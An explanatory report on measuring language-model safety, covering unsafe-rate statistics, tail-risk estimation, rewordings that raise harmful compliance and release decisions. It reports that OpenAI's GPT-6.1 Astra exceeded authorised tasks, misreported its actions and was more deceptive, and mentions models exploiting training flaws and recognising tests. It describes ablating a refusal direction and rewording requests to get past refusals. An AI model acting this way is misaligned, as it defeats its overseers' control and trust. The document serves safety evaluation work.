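A model can also look safe because it fails to finish. In one test, VibeThinker-3B received 1,200 harmful requests but gave a final answer to only 765, of which 140 were unsafe. The other 435 responses never got past the written reasoning. The unsafe rate depends on how the developer counts them:

- Leaving them out gives 140/765, or 18.3%.
- Counting them as safe gives 140/1,200, or 11.7%.
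- Counting them as unsafe gives 575/1,200, or 47.9%.

The lower figure of 11.7% is not evidence that the model refuses better. Most of the unfinished responses kept repeating the same passages because the model always chose its most likely next token. With random sampling, the same model gave a final answer 97.1% of the time on a related set of harmful requests. People using the model with those settings would therefore receive many answers that the first test did not measure.

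Commercial models raise a similar problem. In 17.6% of cases on the same test set, GPT-5.5 returned nothing or its provider blocked the request. Latif and colleagues counted these cases as safe, which gave an unsafe rate of 2.5%. The rate was 3.0% among the answers the judge read. Provider blocks may well protect users, but they are evidence of how the product's filters behave and only weak evidence of what the model learned.

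### Repeated answers and repeated training

Safety tests that use one answer per request can be unreliable. Latif and colleagues tested the same GRPO model twice this way, and the results differed on whether it was safer than the starting model. In both tests the model always generated the most likely token, which should produce the same text each time, but at most one response in 100 was identical. The likely cause is tiny rounding differences in the computation, which can change one token and then everything after it.

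Sampling more answers reduces this noise. If a test uses n requests and K answers to each, the squared standard error of the unsafe rate is

(V + W/K) / n

Here V is the variance between requests in the probability p of an unsafe answer, and W is the average of p(1 − p). If 20% of requests get an unsafe answer half the time and the rest never do, V = 0.04 and W = 0.05. With 200 requests, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points with one answer per request and 1.5 with eight. It would still be 1.4 with unlimited answers, because the estimate depends on which requests were sampled.

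Repeated answers help more when the developer compares two models on the same requests. If the same requests are difficult for both models, V cancels out of the difference. In this example, the standard error of the difference falls from 2.2 points with one answer per request to 0.8 with eight.

Sampling many answers can also uncover harm that a single answer would not show. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests with no special attack. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

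| Model | One most-likely answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Judge errors could inflate the figures in the last column. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would flag about 63% of requests at least once even if every answer were safe. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, at least on its answers.

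A finished model can be tested without repeating its training, but a claim that the training method teaches the objective needs several runs, because what a model learns can depend on chance. In the study of hard mathematics problems, about a fifth of the problems changed category across three runs of Qwen2.5-0.5B that used the same method. If a developer trains several models and releases the one with the best test score, that score is probably too high, so the chosen model needs to be tested again on new requests.

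### Reworded requests

Latif and colleagues also reworded the requests in SORRY-Bench in 20 ways, including slang, persuasion, translation and codes. SORRY-Bench's own judge measured how often each model complied:

| Model | Original wording | Most effective rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.1% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0% | 26.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2% | 58.5% |
| VibeThinker-3B | 38.5% | 58.8% |

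The small Qwen model appears the safest of the four on the original wording but is the least safe by a wide margin after rewording.

Claude Opus 4.8 complied with only 0.8% of coded requests on average, but someone would have to read the replies to tell whether it refused the rest. The scoring program decoded every reply as if it were in code, so a reply in plain English turned into nonsense and counted as harmless. A model that couldn't read the code would get the same score.

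Rewording a request can make a harmful answer more likely even when the rewording isn't designed as an attack. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request and used the estimation method described below to find the most dangerous one. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 100 original requests 100 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of them. With the most dangerous paraphrases, the share was 61%. A developer who tests only one wording can therefore miss most of the requests that a model handles badly.

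### What a clean test proves

Suppose none of n independent answers is harmful. If the true probability of harm is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. Setting it to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p,

p ≈ 3/n

| Clean answers | Highest plausible rate | Harmful answers per million at that rate |
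|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

A model that gives no harmful answers in a test of 3,000 could therefore still give one harmful answer in 1,000. If one of the 3,000 answers is harmful, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, or one in 630.

The rule has two conditions that are easy to break. First, the test requests must be an independent random sample of the requests the model will receive. If a test collects 100 answers to each of only 30 requests, up to 10% of other requests could still lead to harmful answers, even if all 3,000 answers are safe. Second, the judge must notice harmful answers. If it catches only 80% of them, the limit becomes 3/(0.8n), so after 3,000 clean verdicts as many as one answer in 800 could still be harmful.

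Repeated attempts also weaken the result. A model with a true harm rate of one in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing a test of 3,000 answers with no failures. If a developer tests ten versions of the model, with small changes that don't lower the rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

### Estimating rare harm with fewer answers

Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed for each request. The tester samples from a related model that gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for the difference. Angell and colleagues do this in five steps:

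1. Find a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and is linked to refusing. Partly removing this direction while the model writes produces a less safe version.
2. Keep the unsafe version close to the original. At each token, its probabilities can be mixed with the original model's, and after a chosen number of tokens the original model can take over.
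3. Choose the strength of the change, the mixture and the switching point on a tenth of the requests. The best setting is the one that makes the original model's own harmful answers most probable.
4. Sample answers from the unsafe version and let a judge mark each as harmful or not.
5. Weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version, and average over all the answers.

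In symbols, for k answers to a request x, the estimate is

P(harm | x) ≈ (1/k) · Σ [ π(yᵢ | x) / q(yᵢ | x) ] · h(yᵢ)

where π is the original model, q is the unsafe version, and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model gives one particular harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and the unsafe version gives it with probability 0.2. Each appearance of the answer is weighted by 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, it should appear about 100 times, so the estimate is about 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, the correct probability. Sampling 500 answers directly from the original model would miss this answer about 95% of the time.

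Real harmful answers vary, so their weights vary, which makes the savings smaller than in this ideal case. In Angell and colleagues' tests, the method matched estimates from 10,000 direct samples with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. It also worked for made-up facts and excessive agreement with the user, two faults that ordinary questions can bring out, although those tests used only 20 questions per fault.

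The main danger is a harmful answer that the unsafe version rarely gives. Suppose the original model has a second harmful answer, also with probability 0.0001, but the unsafe version gives it with probability 0.00001. A sample of 500 misses it 99.5% of the time, leaving the estimate at about half the true total. If the answer does appear, its weight of 10 raises the estimate to about 0.02, roughly a hundred times the true total. The formula is therefore correct on average even though almost every individual estimate is wrong. Mixing in the original model's probabilities makes extreme weights less likely.

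The smallest estimates are also hard to check. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harm. By the 3/n rule, finding no harm in 10,000 samples only shows that the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. Some of their estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion, and a direct test of that size could not confirm them.

The method needs access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models often lack. The judge's mistakes also carry over into the method's results. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that don't write out their reasoning, though they describe extensions to reasoning models and longer conversations.

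Estimates for individual requests can also help predict the risk from new ones. If F is the share of test requests whose probability of harm is at most some limit, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds the limit is 1 − F^n. With F = 99.9% and 1,000 new requests, this chance is 63%. Such predictions were accurate when Angell and colleagues split their 7,725 paraphrases at random into a test set and a "deployment" set. Prediction is harder for real users, because both sets came from the same 309 original requests and real users will ask about other things.

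### Four verdicts

The evidence can support four verdicts on whether the model learned the objective.

| Verdict | Evidence | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | The highest plausible harm rate is below the pass mark | Release for the uses tested |
| Learned only on the surrogate | The training score is good, but the model fails the independent test | Change the objective or the judge |
| Not learned | The model fails on both | Repair the signal, add data or change the method |
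| Not determinable | The results fit both a pass and a failure, or no reliable judge exists | Gather better evidence, and limit or delay release |

Suppose the limit is one harmful answer in 1,000 (0.1%) and the developer tests 10,000 independent answers. If two are harmful, the highest plausible rate is about 0.06%, so the model passes. If 30 are harmful, even the lowest plausible rate is about 0.2%, so it fails. If eight are harmful, the observed rate of 0.08% is below the limit, but the true rate could be as high as 0.14%. The developer then can't tell whether the model meets the limit and should collect more answers under a plan fixed in advance.

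A test result showing that a model learned the objective applies only to the conditions tested. A model that passed when tested as a chatbot needs another test before it gets access to email or a company's files, because that access lets it cause harm through actions as well as words.

If the model learned only the surrogate, more training on the same reward may make the problem worse. The developer should instead read the answers on which the training judge and the independent test disagree, and change the reward to match the target. If the only problem is that the good behaviour disappears without the safety prompt, further training without the prompt may fix it.

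A model that has not learned the objective may still be able to, so before giving up, the developer can check whether training had a signal and try a warm start, easier examples or another method. A safeguard outside training may also be enough. If one in 200 of a model's answers is harmful and a filter blocks 95% of those, one in 4,000 of all its answers is harmful and gets past the filter. But the filter may be weaker on the kinds of harmful answers this model tends to give, so the developer has to test the two together. A filter is little help if the developer publishes the model's weights, because users can then run the model without the filter.

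When the result can't be determined, more samples help only if the judge is reliable. For research judgements that people can't check, more verdicts from the same reviewers would leave the same doubt. The developer can then restrict the model to work whose results people can verify, require approval for risky actions, or not release it.

Similar doubts can also hold up training. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it used smaller runs to "establish more evidence of alignment".

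### Release decisions at OpenAI

In September 2026, after internal alignment tests, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, went beyond the tasks that users had authorised, and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

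The model had also become less likely to give up on a difficult task, which was an improvement. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) describes a trade-off between this persistence and staying within authorised limits. A reward for finishing tasks could make a model both more persistent and more likely to exceed those limits if it didn't also penalise unauthorised steps, but the news reports don't establish that this happened.

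The public accounts support the conclusion that this version of GPT-6.1 Astra failed OpenAI's standard, but they do not show that the model could not have learned honesty about its actions or respect for limits. OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause and continue refining the model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (2026). Determining whether the model failed to learn the objective or learned it only on the surrogate would require the training rewards as well as the test results. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still named GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

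OpenAI has also begun to require written arguments for safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because the company doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

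Under OpenAI's training safety guidelines, developers should penalise models that exploit flaws in their training tasks, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They should also track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds at which such recognition blocks further progress. 卜 adds in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that another team member must look for holes in the safety case and write a dissenting report. Each senior reviewer can veto the run, and auditors must have enough access to check the claims.

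These guidelines cover reinforcement-learning runs, and other rules govern deployment, so a model that meets the guidelines could still be unfit for release. In its November post, OpenAI says that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before release to the public. The test in each review is whether the model and its safeguards together are sufficient for what the model can do and the access it will have.
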